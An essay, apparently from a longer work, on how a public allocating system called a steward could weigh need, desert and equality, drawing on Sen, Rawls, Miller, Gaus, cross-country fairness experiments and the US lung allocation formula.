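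According to *The Ideal and the Real*, The New Republic's review of the book, a grand theory of justice supports each child's claim. In The Independent's review, the economic egalitarian backs Bob, the libertarian backs Carla, and the utilitarian hesitates before settling on Anne, who would get the most pleasure from the instrument. The utilitarian has good reason to hesitate, because a child with nothing might gain more happiness from a flute he plays badly than Anne would from one she plays well. Sen adds that Marxists would side with the libertarians, since both think people have a right to what their labour produces.

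Carla's claim rests on desert, though it mixes effort with ownership. If she had made the flute in ten minutes without trying, she would still have a claim as its maker, but little claim to a reward for hard work. Bob's claim rests on need or on equality, and the story doesn't separate them. A flute is hardly a necessity, so equality may be the better reading. If Anne and Carla had no toys either, Bob would be just as badly off, but equality would no longer favour him over them.

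Sen's example doesn't map exactly onto need, desert and equality, because Anne's claim rests on none of them. She appeals to use, or benefit, meaning the good that would come of her having the flute. A hospital that gives a scarce drug to the patient most likely to recover applies the same criterion. A steward that scored people only on need, desert and equality could not take her claim into account.

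The children agree about the facts and agree that the flute would be good for whoever gets it, but they disagree about the principles that should govern who gets what. Sen thinks each principle is impartial, in that an outsider with nothing at stake could defend it, and that several such principles can survive careful scrutiny and still lead to different choices of child. He directs this argument against Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society and expected them to settle on one set.

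In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, which shares its title with his later book, Sen (2008) argues that people can judge one arrangement more just than another without first describing a perfectly just society. Similarly, someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without knowing what the best painting in the world would look like. Gilardone (2019) reads Sen as looking for partial agreements, which people reach by comparing their arguments in public, considering the context and what their society most needs at the time. In the flute case, everyone could agree not to give it to a fourth child who has a roomful of toys, can't play and had no part in making it. But that agreement doesn't help them choose between Anne, Bob and Carla, one of whom has to get the flute.

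Drawing lots still requires weighing the claims, because giving each child a one-in-three chance is fair only if the claims are equally strong. If Carla's claim were twice as strong as each of the others, she could ask for a one-in-two chance.

### Three things a neutral rule could be

People who ask for a neutral rule may want different things. One is neutrality in justification, which means that the reasons for the rule don't assume that one religion or way of life is better than another. Another is neutrality of effect, which means that the rule makes no way of life harder to follow than any other. A third is neutrality between criteria, which means that the rule doesn't favour need, desert or equality over the others.

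Public reason requires neutrality only in how a policy is justified, not in its effects. Suppose a steward gives priority for flats to people with long records of paid work, because their taxes paid for the buildings. A religious community whose men study scripture full time would receive fewer flats. The justification can still be neutral, because it contains nothing against religious study. It would stop being neutral if officials added that a life of study is wasted. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any basic institutions will influence which ways of life attract followers. The community could still object that the policy counts contributions too narrowly, and other citizens could accept that complaint.

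All three children can pass this test, though neutrality in justification rules out some arguments for each of them. Anne would fail it if she argued that music is the highest human activity, but she can say instead that the flute would otherwise lie unused.

The same test applies to weights. One legislator wants desert to count heavily because he believes idleness is a sin, and another wants the same because she believes those who share the benefits of cooperation should share the work. Only the second has a public reason. Both would write the same number into the steward's objective, and nobody could tell from the number which reason was used to justify it.

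### Equal weights on unequal scales

Neutrality between criteria seems easier to achieve, because the steward's makers could give each criterion the same weight. Suppose a city's steward has one flat to give to one of three applicants. It scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on need (the risk of homelessness), desert (years of work or of caring for others) and equality (how much less than an equal share of the city's help they have had).

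| Applicant | Need | Desert | Equality | Raw total | Rescaled, first city | Rescaled, second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 40 | 150 | **1.50** | 1.37 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 40 | 160 | 1.30 | **1.43** |
| C | 55 | 35 | 75 | **165** | 1.40 | 1.30 |

If the steward adds up the raw scores, C gets the flat. An engineer might object that the scores aren't comparable. In this city everyone's need falls between 40 and 90, while desert and equality run from 0 to 100, so need can affect the totals less. A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the lowest score in the city becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A's need is then (80 − 40) ÷ 50, or 0.8, B's is 0.2 and C's is 0.3. For desert and equality, the steward divides each score by 100. A now comes first, with 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.50.

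In a second city, need also ranges from 40 to 90, but desert ranges only from 20 to 80. B's desert score becomes (70 − 20) ÷ 60, or 0.83, while A's becomes 0.17 and C's 0.25, so B now gets the flat.

All three calculations use the same scores for the applicants and weight the criteria equally. The results differ because dividing by a range sets how much each point adds to the total. A and B tie on equality, A leads by 30 points on need, and B leads by 40 on desert, so B is ahead on raw scores. In the first city, a point of need adds one fiftieth and a point of desert adds one hundredth, so need counts double. A's lead is then worth 0.6 and B's 0.4, which puts A ahead. In the second city, a point of desert adds one sixtieth, so B's lead is worth about 0.67 while A's is still worth 0.6, and B is ahead again.

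The rescaling also lets households that never applied for a flat affect who gets it. If a very comfortable household with a need score of 0 moves into the first city, need runs from 0 to 90, each point counts for less, and the flat goes to C instead of A (the scores are 1.59 for A, 1.66 for B and 1.71 for C). In his lecture, Sen remarks that a comparison between two alternatives is generally a matter between those two, and that nobody should have to bring in an irrelevant third.

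Multiplying the scores instead of adding them avoids part of the problem, because doubling every need score doubles all three products and leaves their order the same. With the raw scores, the products are 96,000 for A, 140,000 for B and 144,375 for C, so C wins. But the ranking still depends on where zero is set on each scale. If the city decides that a score of 40 means no special need and subtracts 40 from each need score, the products become 48,000, 28,000 and 39,375, and A wins.

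### Could anyone justify a scale?

A scale stretched to fit the local range can be hard to defend to the person who loses by it. The city would have to tell A that she lost the flat because a rich family moved to the other side of town. Such a scale may be defensible for criteria that are comparative by nature. Equality plainly depends on what other people have, and perhaps overcrowding depends partly on what is normal locally. But that doesn't justify routinely stretching every criterion to the local range.

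Fixed scales with a public meaning work better. The city could define 0 on need as a secure home and 100 as near certainty of sleeping outdoors within a month, and it could count desert in years up to a maximum of forty. Residents could understand and dispute these definitions. They could also have public reasons to reject a particular measure. Sen criticises Rawls for comparing people's positions by primary goods, which are all-purpose means such as income, because a disabled person can do far less with the same income than an able-bodied person. A wheelchair user could therefore reasonably reject a scale that scored need by income alone.

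Even very good scales don't settle how much weight each criterion should get. No fact makes being a month from homelessness equal to forty years of work. The city has to decide how many extra years of work should outweigh a given difference in risk, and that decision sets the weights. Doubling a scale and halving its weight doesn't change the result, so the city has to justify the scales and weights together as one rule.

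If a legislature votes that need, desert and equality shall count equally, but leaves the choice of measurement scales to whoever prepares the data, that person will in effect choose between A, B and C. Stone and Mittelstadt's worry about unauthorised specialists applies here. A published points formula, such as the one that ranks candidates for donor lungs in the United States, at least makes the rates of exchange between criteria visible. Rawls hoped to avoid such rates on the most basic questions by ranking principles of justice instead of weighing them.

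I don't think this means that every scale is arbitrary.

 

Residents who disagree about the exact rate may still agree about the result. Suppose they all count a point of desert and a point of equality as worth the same, and disagree only about need. C gets the flat if a point of need is worth less than 1.6 points of either, and A gets it if a point of need is worth more. Residents who favour rates of 1.2 and 1.5 therefore agree about this flat. An applicant with scores of 45, 25 and 35 would lose to A at every rate, because A scores higher on all three criteria. These are partial agreements of the sort Sen has in mind, and a steward could show residents how far each decision depends on the rate. Where it does, they could settle the matter by a vote, as Schwartzman's account allows.

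### How people in sixty countries divided six dollars

Philosophers' examples don't show how widely people disagree about these criteria. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden ran the largest experiment on the question and published the results in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. *Fairness Across the World* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports a sample of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries.

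*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, in which the polling company Gallup questioned representative samples of at least 1,000 people in each country in 2018. Each participant acted as a spectator, an outsider with no money at stake, and decided the pay of two real workers whom the researchers had recruited online. One worker stood to get $6, adjusted for local prices, and the other nothing. The spectator could leave the pay unchanged, move some of the money or split it equally.

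The researchers assigned each spectator at random to one of three groups. They told the luck group that a lottery had picked the worker with the $6, and the merit group that this worker had produced more. They also told the efficiency group about a lottery, but half of any money these spectators moved would be lost. The researchers measured the inequality each spectator left as the difference between the two payments divided by their sum, so 1 means one worker got everything and 0 means an equal split.

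| Group | Who started with the $6 | Choices | Average inequality left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Lottery winner | $6/$0, $4.50/$1.50, $3/$3 | 0.366 |
| Merit | More productive worker | $6/$0, $4.50/$1.50, $3/$3 | 0.678 |
| Efficiency | Lottery winner | $6/$0, $3.60/$1.20, $2/$2 | 0.417 |

Spectators left 85 per cent more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck, but only 14 per cent more when equalising was expensive. The averages for luck and merit are from Rutar (2026), *The world's inequality paradox*, and the one for efficiency is from Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. The 85 per cent compares two averages, and Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, warns against reading it as the share of people who favour unequal pay.

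The result is awkward for an objective like Max's, because a social welfare function that depends only on what people end up with has to treat a $6/$0 split as equally good in the luck group and the merit group. The researchers' estimates imply that more than a third of spectators did not. The cost of redistribution, which such functions are designed to handle, shifted the average much less.

The researchers sort fairness views into three kinds. Egalitarians reject inequality whether it comes from luck or performance, meritocrats accept it only when it reflects performance, and libertarians accept it in both cases. Rutar reports worldwide shares of 37 per cent meritocrats, 37 per cent libertarians and 27 per cent egalitarians, which add up to 101 because of rounding. Meritocrats were most common in Canada (70 per cent), Australia (68) and Italy (65), and libertarians in China (71), Vietnam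 (64) and Uganda (63).

No spectator faced both situations, so the researchers could not classify individuals. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain how they inferred the share of each type instead. They counted people who split the money equally in the merit group as egalitarians, and people who left an inequality in the luck group as libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the share who accepted inequality in the merit group minus the share who accepted it in the luck group. The method assumes that hardly anyone accepts lottery winnings but objects to rewards for performance, which seems safe.

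The three labels are probably too simple, because a choice among three options leaves out most positions in between. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most of their respondents took intermediate positions and that fewer were strict egalitarians or libertarians.

### Disagreement and reasonable disagreement

Disagreement can be widespread without being reasonable in Rawls's sense. The number of people who hold a view doesn't show whether it is reasonable, because a view can rest on poor arguments even if most people in a country act on it, and can be reasonable even if hardly anyone holds it.

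The experiment is still better evidence than an ordinary poll, because the spectators had nothing to gain and knew exactly how the inequality had come about. They disagreed anyway, which fits Rawls's claim that people who agree on the relevant considerations may weigh them differently.

Outside the laboratory, a good deal of the disagreement is about facts. Folkestad (2026), in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, reports Cappelen and Tungodden's argument that people can share the ideal of rewarding effort and still disagree about whether effort or background explains the gaps they see. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, found that in the United States and five European countries, belief in merit strongly predicted meritocrats' views on policy but predicted other people's less well. Convincing evidence from a steward about the causes of inequality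 might therefore bring meritocrats closer together, but it would give egalitarians and libertarians little reason to change their minds.

Self-interest may also shape people's views of fairness more gradually. Almås and colleagues' 2022 review describes an experiment in which Norwegian 15-year-olds from the poorest and least educated families were more often egalitarian than their peers, and a study in which people who had been through unemployment were less willing to recognise what others had earned. The review suggests that people may adopt views that make them feel better about their own position. Such views may still be reasonable, since Rawls lists life experience among the ordinary sources of honest disagreement, but their possible link to self-interest is a reason to ask whether someone would defend the same rule if their position were reversed.

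The libertarian share is the hardest to interpret. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says that people in different countries may understand the word "luck" differently, and that some cultures see a purpose behind every event and leave no room for chance. The experiment counts spectators as libertarian if they leave the lottery result alone, whether they rely on a comprehensive doctrine, such as the belief that fate chose the winner, or on a reason they could offer to anybody, such as that both workers had the same chance. In AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, Almås says the team has yet to study how far these differences correlate with religious belief.

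The spectators were also dividing only six dollars between strangers, far less than is at stake in housing or medical care. A person who lets a lottery winner keep a bonus might not let bad luck leave a family homeless. Spectators also learned nothing about the workers' needs, so the results bear on desert and equality but not on need. *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle* (Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz, 2026) covers need separately, with evidence from the laboratory and the field.

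Rawls's standard concerns what citizens of one society can justify to each other, so disagreement within a country matters more for public reason than the contrast between Norway and China. About three Canadians in ten are not meritocrats, so the makers of a steward in Canada couldn't defend giving desert heavy weight by saying that everyone agrees with it.

### Desert when machines do nearly all the work

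If a machine had made the flute, Anne and Bob would keep their claims, but Carla would lose hers. If AI and robots came to do nearly all productive work, most goods would have no human maker to claim them.

Almås and colleagues' formula for the meritocratic view gives each of two people a share of the total equal to their share of what the two of them produced. If one made three chairs and the other made one, the first gets $6 of an $8 total and the second gets $2. If neither made anything, the formula is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. According to the 2022 review, all the fairness views support an equal split when money arrives like manna from heaven. If one person works for an hour while the other does nothing, the formula gives the worker everything, including whatever the machines made. A sensible meritocrat would apply it only to what human work had added, and the rest would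 need another criterion.

Rawls objected to allocative justice, which divides a given bundle of goods, because the citizens who claim the goods cooperate to produce them. Automation also weakens this objection, since dividing a given bundle describes the problem fairly accurately when citizens no longer cooperate to produce the goods.

The machines would have owners, though, and the owners could say they had saved, invested or invented. That claim might be strong for a founder and weaker for the founder's grandchildren. Others could reply that the AI had learned from texts and pictures that millions of people had made. The old dispute about whether a fortune reflects merit or luck would then continue as a dispute about who made the machines possible.

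Past work is another possible basis for desert. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that developed countries already make large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly. Many pensioners can say they paid in for decades. But a person who turns 20 after the jobs have gone never had the chance to pay in, and a meritocrat would have to call that bad luck. The proposals Trammell and Ho compare, from a cash income for everyone to shares in the machines, don't depend on what anyone has done.

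People would presumably still raise children, look after their parents, coach teams and learn instruments, and a steward could reward the effort. It would have to watch people closely and decide which activities count. Caring for a sick neighbour would be an easy case, but prayer and chess would be harder. Ranking them could commit the steward to a view about what makes a life worthwhile, which neutrality in justification forbids.

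That leaves desert under announced rules, which Rawls accepts even though he rejects rewards for moral worth. If a city promised a larger flat to anyone who spent five years caring for a neighbour, it would owe the flat to the people who did so, even if machines could do the same work. But the city can't use this kind of desert to decide how large a flat to promise, because nobody has earned anything until the rule exists.

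## Rawls's proposal to rank principles of justice instead of weighing them

If a city wants its steward to trade years of work against the risk of homelessness, it needs a rate of exchange, which residents can choose by voting. Rawls hoped that citizens could agree on more than a voting procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he proposed putting principles of justice in a strict order, so that people would seldom have to weigh one against another.

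### The priority problem

Rawls calls a view intuitionist if it has several basic principles of justice and no rule for settling conflicts between them, so that people have to strike whatever balance seems right. He thinks most everyday ideas of justice are like this. People judging whether a wage is fair consider skill, training, effort, responsibility, danger and need, and nobody would go by one of these alone. But people with more education tend to stress skill, people with less tend to stress need, and the resulting wages partly reflect which group has more power.

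An intuitionist can still be consistent. Rawls imagines a graph with total satisfaction on one axis and equality on the other, and a person who draws curves through the combinations she finds equally just. The slope of a curve shows how much total satisfaction she would give up for a little more equality, and anyone who has seen her curves can predict her judgments. Someone else could accept the same two principles and draw different curves, and neither could give the other a reason for the difference. At that point, Rawls writes, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". He calls this the priority problem.

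With enough data, a steward that learned how to weigh its criteria from people's past decisions might predict quite accurately how most residents would allocate a flat. Its operators could then tell a disappointed applicant that most people would have turned her down too, but that would not give her a reason for weighing the criteria as most people do.

Rawls doesn't think intuitionism is irrational, and he allows that it may be true. He also says that if people's intuitive priorities agreed, it would hardly matter in practice that nobody could state the principle behind them. How people in sixty countries divided six dollars suggests that their priorities differ.

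### Principles in order

Utilitarians avoid having to weigh principles against each other because they have only one, which is to produce the greatest total satisfaction. Rawls keeps several principles and orders them as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Equal basic liberties come first. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, meaning that people with similar talents and ambition should have similar prospects whatever family they were born into. The difference principle comes last, and permits economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. A society that follows this order may not give up any basic liberty for higher incomes.

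The order works only if the earlier principles make limited demands that a society can fully meet. If maximising total satisfaction came first, there would always be a little more to gain, and the later principles would never apply. Rawls concedes that a strict order can't be exactly right in general, but he offers it as a good approximation under favourable conditions.

Rawls's main argument for ranking the principles is that people would want it if they chose without knowing their own place in society, a situation he calls the original position. They would realise that the rich and the poor weigh principles differently, so they would settle the priorities along with the principles.

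A second argument concerns weights directly. Suppose a society has two groups, one luckier than the other in birth and talent. It can maximise the prospects of the lucky group, those of the unlucky group, or a weighted average. Rawls thinks that giving any weight to the lucky group's gains favours people whom luck has already favoured, so they should gain only when this also helps the others. The argument is rather quick, because someone could give a rich person's gain a little weight simply because it is good for that person, without thinking that being lucky made them deserve it.

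Rawls notes that, in general, no continuous numerical function can represent a strict order of this kind. This creates a difficulty for engineers who train a system to maximise a single score. They could approximate the order by giving liberty an enormous weight, but a large enough gain in income would still outweigh a small loss of liberty. They could instead make the liberties fixed limits on what the system may do, but would then have to check that its learned objective respected those limits.

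### Four ways to divide one economy

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) describes experiments in which groups chose principles of distribution. Participants began with a practice problem that lists yearly household incomes for five classes under four possible distributions and shows how far the principles can diverge.

| Distribution | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High | Total |
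|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | **$108,000** |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $106,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $91,000 |

The totals assume that the classes are equally large. Distribution 1 is best if the aim is the greatest sum of benefits and every dollar counts as an equal benefit. The difference principle favours distribution 4, where the poorest class has $15,000. Distribution 3 is best if the aim is to guarantee a minimum of $14,000 and then maximise the total. Even distribution 2 is best if the aim is to limit the gap between the top and the bottom to $15,000 and then maximise the total.

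Max's formula for aversion to inequality illustrates how demanding the difference principle is. The formula favours distribution 1 when η is 0.5, distribution 3 when η is 1, and distribution 4 only when η is above about 6. The difference principle is the limiting case, in which no gain to anyone else can make up for a loss to the poorest.

Many people will think this goes too far, because moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 gives the poorest class $1,000 and costs the top three classes $16,000 between them. Rawls expects such cases to be rare, because when better-off people stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain down. In distribution 3, a tax of $1,001 on the top class would raise the poorest to $15,001. The poorest would then have more than in distribution 4, and no other class would have less than in distribution 4.

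A steward that could move money easily would make Rawls's reply more convincing. But the difference principle would require the steward to continue past $1,001, until further taxes reduced production so much that the poorest began to lose. Finding that point would again require forecasting how people respond to taxes, and economists may dispute the forecast.

### Who is worst off?

Applying the difference principle requires knowing only who is worst off and which arrangement that person would rationally prefer, not how much a gain to one person matters compared with a loss to another. When a steward adds up scores for need, desert and equality, stretching one of the scales can change which option scores highest, but stretching a single scale can't change who is lowest on it.

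Rawls still needs weights when several goods matter. He compares people's positions by an index of primary goods, and the goods that vary between people are mainly income, wealth and the powers that go with positions of authority. Suppose one group has $14,000 a year and some say in how its workplace runs, and another has $15,000 and no say in anything. A steward can't tell which group is worse off without weights for money and authority. Rawls answers that we need weights only for the worst-off group, and can estimate them by asking which combination of goods a member of that group would rationally prefer. But this assumes that we have already identified the group. He also assumes that income and authority usually go together, which might not hold if a steward ran the economy and people had comfortable incomes but little control.

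Rawls also has to decide who belongs to the worst-off group. He suggests counting everyone who has no more than a typical unskilled worker, or everyone with less than half the median income, and he admits that any such method is somewhat ad hoc. Under the second definition, none of the four distributions in the table has a worst-off group, because even in distribution 1 the lowest income is exactly half the median.

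That definition could also mislead a system that optimised for it. Suppose one person has $8,000, another has $14,000, and the median is $24,000. Only the first person falls below half the median, so the average income of the group below that line is $8,000. If the median rises to $30,000, both people fall below the line and the average becomes $11,000, though neither person has more money. A steward that maximised this average would count the change as an improvement.

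Rawls sets illness and disability aside by assuming that everyone's needs lie within a normal range. A steward that allocated medical care couldn't assume this. If it applied the difference principle to individual patients, it might spend most of its budget on one very ill person whom it could barely help. Rawls could reply that the principle applies to the main institutions of a society and to typical positions within it, such as that of the unskilled worker. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it means the steward needs another rule for allocating medical care and flats.

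### Falling back on a minimum

Rawls later counted the social minimum, but not the difference principle, as a constitutional essential, and he treated his own theory as one reasonable conception of justice among several. *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice* describes this as a fundamental move away from his earlier claim that social justice requires the difference principle. On the later view, citizens could insist that a steward's objective secure everyone's basic needs. They could also argue for maximising the prospects of the poorest, but other reasonable citizens could reject this.

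This makes a steward's objective easier to justify, but someone has to set the minimum. In the table, a minimum of $12,000 allows distribution 1, and a minimum of $13,000 leads to distribution 3. Rawls raised this problem in 1971 against people who wanted to maximise average benefit above a guaranteed minimum. They could not explain why they chose a particular level, and he suspected that some of them were adjusting it until it matched what the difference principle would require. In the table, a minimum of $15,000 gives the same result as the difference principle.

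### Choosing a principle without knowing your income

Rawls tried to work out what people in the original position would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubted that one philosopher could predict the result of a discussion among people with different lives, so they held the discussion in a laboratory. Researchers have since used this approach to study which principles an AI should follow.

Each group of five university students read about four principles: the difference principle, the highest average income, the highest average above a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. They then took a test to show that they understood them. In most versions they practised by making individual choices that earned them $1 for every $10,000 of income in a randomly drawn class. Finally the group discussed the principles, along with any that members proposed,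 and tried to agree on one by secret ballot. If they agreed, the researchers paid them from a distribution that fitted their choice, and if not, from one picked at random. In most versions another random draw decided each person's class, so nobody knew who would end up poor.

The researchers ran 98 experiments in Canada, the United States and Poland, and 81 groups settled on a principle. One group chose the difference principle, ten chose the highest average income, and about 78 per cent chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. One participant did not want people to starve but also did not want a cap on their own income, and many groups resolved the same tension by choosing a floor.

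Surprisingly, only seven of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous failed to agree. All seven were in Warsaw, where the researchers ended the experiment at the first deadlock. Participants in Poland and North America differed considerably in their attitudes to luck, risk and helping others, but this had little effect on which principle they chose. In the standard version, all 14 North American groups and nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached a decision chose a floor. The researchers also tried larger gaps between rich and poor, choices about losses instead of gains, and instructions that never mentioned justice. In some versions the students earned their money by correcting spelling mistakes in sociology texts, and learned what the task was only after choosing a principle.

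The groups agreed much less about the level of the floor. The average was $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland, $11,272 in Florida and $19,733 in Warsaw, and groups at the same university often differed by several thousand dollars.

It is hard to know whether the students were thinking about justice or about their own risks. In the original position, Rawls's imagined people know almost nothing about themselves, but these students knew their talents and ambitions, and one thought the group's aim was to leave with as much money as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who pointed out that people insure their houses against fire because losing everything would be a calamity, not because they want to maximise the worst outcome. A student who chose a floor may have been buying cheap insurance. The stakes were also lower than in a real society, where poverty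 can damage someone's health, since a student in the lowest class might lose only a few dollars.

Later results differ in ways that support this concern. In Teng, Yang and Wang's experiment, a clear majority of participants followed the difference principle when losing primary goods carried a severe penalty, and more than a third still did when the penalty was smaller. *Decisions behind the veil* (2018) found wide support for both the greatest total benefit and fair equality of opportunity, but participants ranked total benefit strictly first, which is not Rawls's order.

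Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a dominant choice behind a veil of ignorance is evidence for a principle if the veil is effective and robust. Support for a floor held up across countries, but support for the difference principle seems to depend on how much the poorest stand to lose. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can agree on a floor than that they reject the difference principle. They also suggest that groups can set the level of the floor through discussion, since the groups with a floor did so.

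### Does anyone deserve a larger share?

None of the four principles includes desert, and Rawls deliberately left it out of his own theory. He objects to matching income to moral worth. He points out that wages depend on supply and demand, and that nobody thinks singers become worse people when audiences lose interest in them. Rewarding conscientious effort comes closer to rewarding moral worth, but people's willingness to try depends partly on unearned abilities and circumstances, and he sees no way to correct for this.

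Rawls also thinks a society can't base its principles of justice on rewarding moral worth. He defines moral worth as having a sense of justice, so a society needs principles of justice before it can say who has moral worth. He compares an economy designed to reward virtue to a system of property set up to punish thieves.

In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), the British political philosopher David Miller defends the idea that people deserve rewards for what they do and contribute, not for being virtuous. A singer whom nobody wants to hear any longer contributes less, whatever her character, so the example isn't an objection to his view. He also denies that people must deserve their talents before they can deserve anything for using them. A swimmer did nothing to earn her long arms, but most people would say she deserves the medal if she wins.

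Miller rejects a single ranking and holds that the right principle depends on how people are related. In a close community, such as a family, people should help one another according to need. In an association that people join for mutual advantage, such as a firm, rewards should follow contribution. Citizens owe one another equality, above all equal rights. He supports this partly with evidence about what people believe, which he thinks a theory of justice should take seriously. The behaviour of the spectators in sixty countries, who left far more inequality in place when it reflected performance, seems to support his view. Rawls would trust such evidence less, because he thinks custom and people's own positions influence their everyday ideas of justice.

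On Miller's view, a steward could use need for some goods, contribution for others and equality for the rest, instead of applying one weighting to everything. But a subsidised flat doesn't clearly belong to any one relationship. The applicants are fellow citizens, and they may also be neighbours whose needs matter to the community and workers whose taxes paid for the building. The steward would still have to weigh the criteria in such cases, though perhaps less often than if it weighed them for every good.

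### Disagreement about the good and about justice

Miller and Rawls disagree about justice, and both are presumably reasonable. Such disagreement is the basis of what philosophers call the asymmetry objection to public reason. Public reason excludes views of the good life from lawmaking because reasonable people disagree about them, but reasonable people disagree about justice too. Critics ask why, if disagreement rules out a steward that favours religious study, it doesn't also rule out one that favours the poorest.

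According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Quong replies that disputes about religion and the good life go deeper than disputes about justice and lack the common ground that reasonable people have when they argue about justice. Two citizens who disagree about whether years of work should count towards a flat may both accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation among free and equal people, and each can see the other's argument as an attempt to work out what that means. A believer and an atheist who disagree about whether working on the Sabbath is wrong may share no premise to start from. Unlike the citizen who loses the argument about flats, an atheist who had to obey a Sabbath law would not have heard reasons of a kind she accepts.

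Not every dispute fits this pattern. Two music lovers may share all the relevant standards and disagree only about whether opera is better than jazz. Quong could answer that the city still can't rely on those standards, because most citizens don't share them. Deep disagreements about justice are harder for him to answer. Some libertarians think people own outright what they earn, and deny that citizens produce a common stock they must divide fairly. Quong could say that people who reject fair cooperation are not reasonable in the technical sense. That might exclude a lot of people, although we can't tell how many of the spectators who left a lottery winner's money alone hold such a strict view.

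Even if Quong is right that a government may act on a reasonable conception of justice that some citizens reject, he hasn't shown which conception a steward should follow.

### Rules that everyone prefers to no rule

Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher, accepts that people can reasonably disagree about justice, just as they can about the good. If each citizen could veto every rule except their favourite, no rule would be left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Gaus avoids this result by comparing each rule with having no rule at all. People benefit from living under shared rules, so they have reason to accept many that they don't think are best.

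Suppose a city has only two residents, Dina and Omar, who rank four rules for assigning flats and the option of having no rule.

| Option | Dina's ranking | Omar's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Need first, with some credit for work | 1 | 3 |
| Work first, with a guaranteed minimum | 2 | 1 |
| A lottery among all applicants | 3 | 4 |
| Work record only | 5 | 2 |
| No rule | 4 | 5 |

Dina would rather have no rule than one based only on work records, so that rule is out. Both residents prefer the other three rules to having none, and Gaus calls such rules eligible. The lottery then drops out because both residents rank the first two rules above it. Dina and Omar disagree about which of the remaining two is better, and no argument that both must accept settles the question.

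Gaus thought that social evolution could settle the matter. As more people followed one rule, others would have reason to join them, because sharing a rule is worth more to them than insisting on the one they prefer. Historical accident might determine which rule won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in his last book (2021) he concluded that this process would fail in many cases, but that diverse people who adjust freely to one another can converge more often.

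A steward could speed this up by asking residents for their rankings, working out which rules were eligible and announcing one, which people would follow because they expected others to. Neither Dina nor Omar could say that having no rule would be better. But Omar could ask why the steward had picked Dina's favourite, and any reason it gave would support the opposite choice equally well. That may not matter much for one rule, because somebody had to settle it. Over hundreds of rules, however, a steward could favour people like Dina every time, and each rule would still pass Gaus's test. Omar could then fairly complain about the pattern, even if he had no good complaint about any single rule. A vote or a lottery among the eligible rules would make such a pattern less likely, or at least easier to justify, and neither requires the steward's judgment.

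The test also depends on how bad it would be to have no rule. In a city with plenty of private landlords, people can reject an unfair rule for public flats because they can rent elsewhere. If a steward controlled the whole food supply, having no rule might mean hunger, and nearly everyone would prefer even a grossly unfair rationing scheme. The more a society depended on its steward, the more rules would be eligible, including very unjust ones. Citizens would therefore need protections that don't depend on this comparison, such as basic liberties and a social minimum. A legislature could first rule out anything that violated those protections, then have the steward work out which remaining rules were eligible, and put those to a vote.

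## Donor lungs in the United States: weights chosen in public

The United States already ranks patients for donor lungs by a formula whose weights came out of public debate. Since March 2023, every patient on the waiting list has had a composite allocation score, and the compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing donated organs under federal supervision, publishes the formula, its weights and summaries of the meetings about them. Two of the inputs come from statistical models, but the score is a simple sum, and anyone can check how it trades one criterion against another.

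### What earns points

The previous policy sorted patients into groups, partly by distance from the donor hospital, and ranked them by medical score only within each group. In an example from Valapour et al., a patient 248 nautical miles away would get an offer before a patient 252 miles away with a higher medical score, because a boundary ran between them. The composite score has no such boundaries. Greater distance lowers a patient's score, but enough urgency can make up for it.

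In its briefing paper for the change, OPTN (2021) divided the score into five components: urgency, outcomes after transplant, biological disadvantage, patient access and efficiency. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). The newer set took effect on 7 May 2026.

| Criterion | What earns points | Weight until May 2026 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
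| Medical urgency | Fewer expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | More expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Fewer compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Fewer compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Fewer compatible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
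| Past donation | Having given an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Ease of placement | Shorter distance between donor and transplant hospitals | 10 | 15 |

Urgency measures need, and survival after transplant measures benefit, the basis of Anne's claim to the flute. The points for blood type, antibodies and height serve equality by compensating patients who match few donors. The points for past donors are based on something close to desert under announced rules. The points for children could be based on need, or on the idea that people who have had fewer years have a stronger claim to more. Distance counts because long journeys cost money and can damage the lungs, not because it affects any patient's claim.

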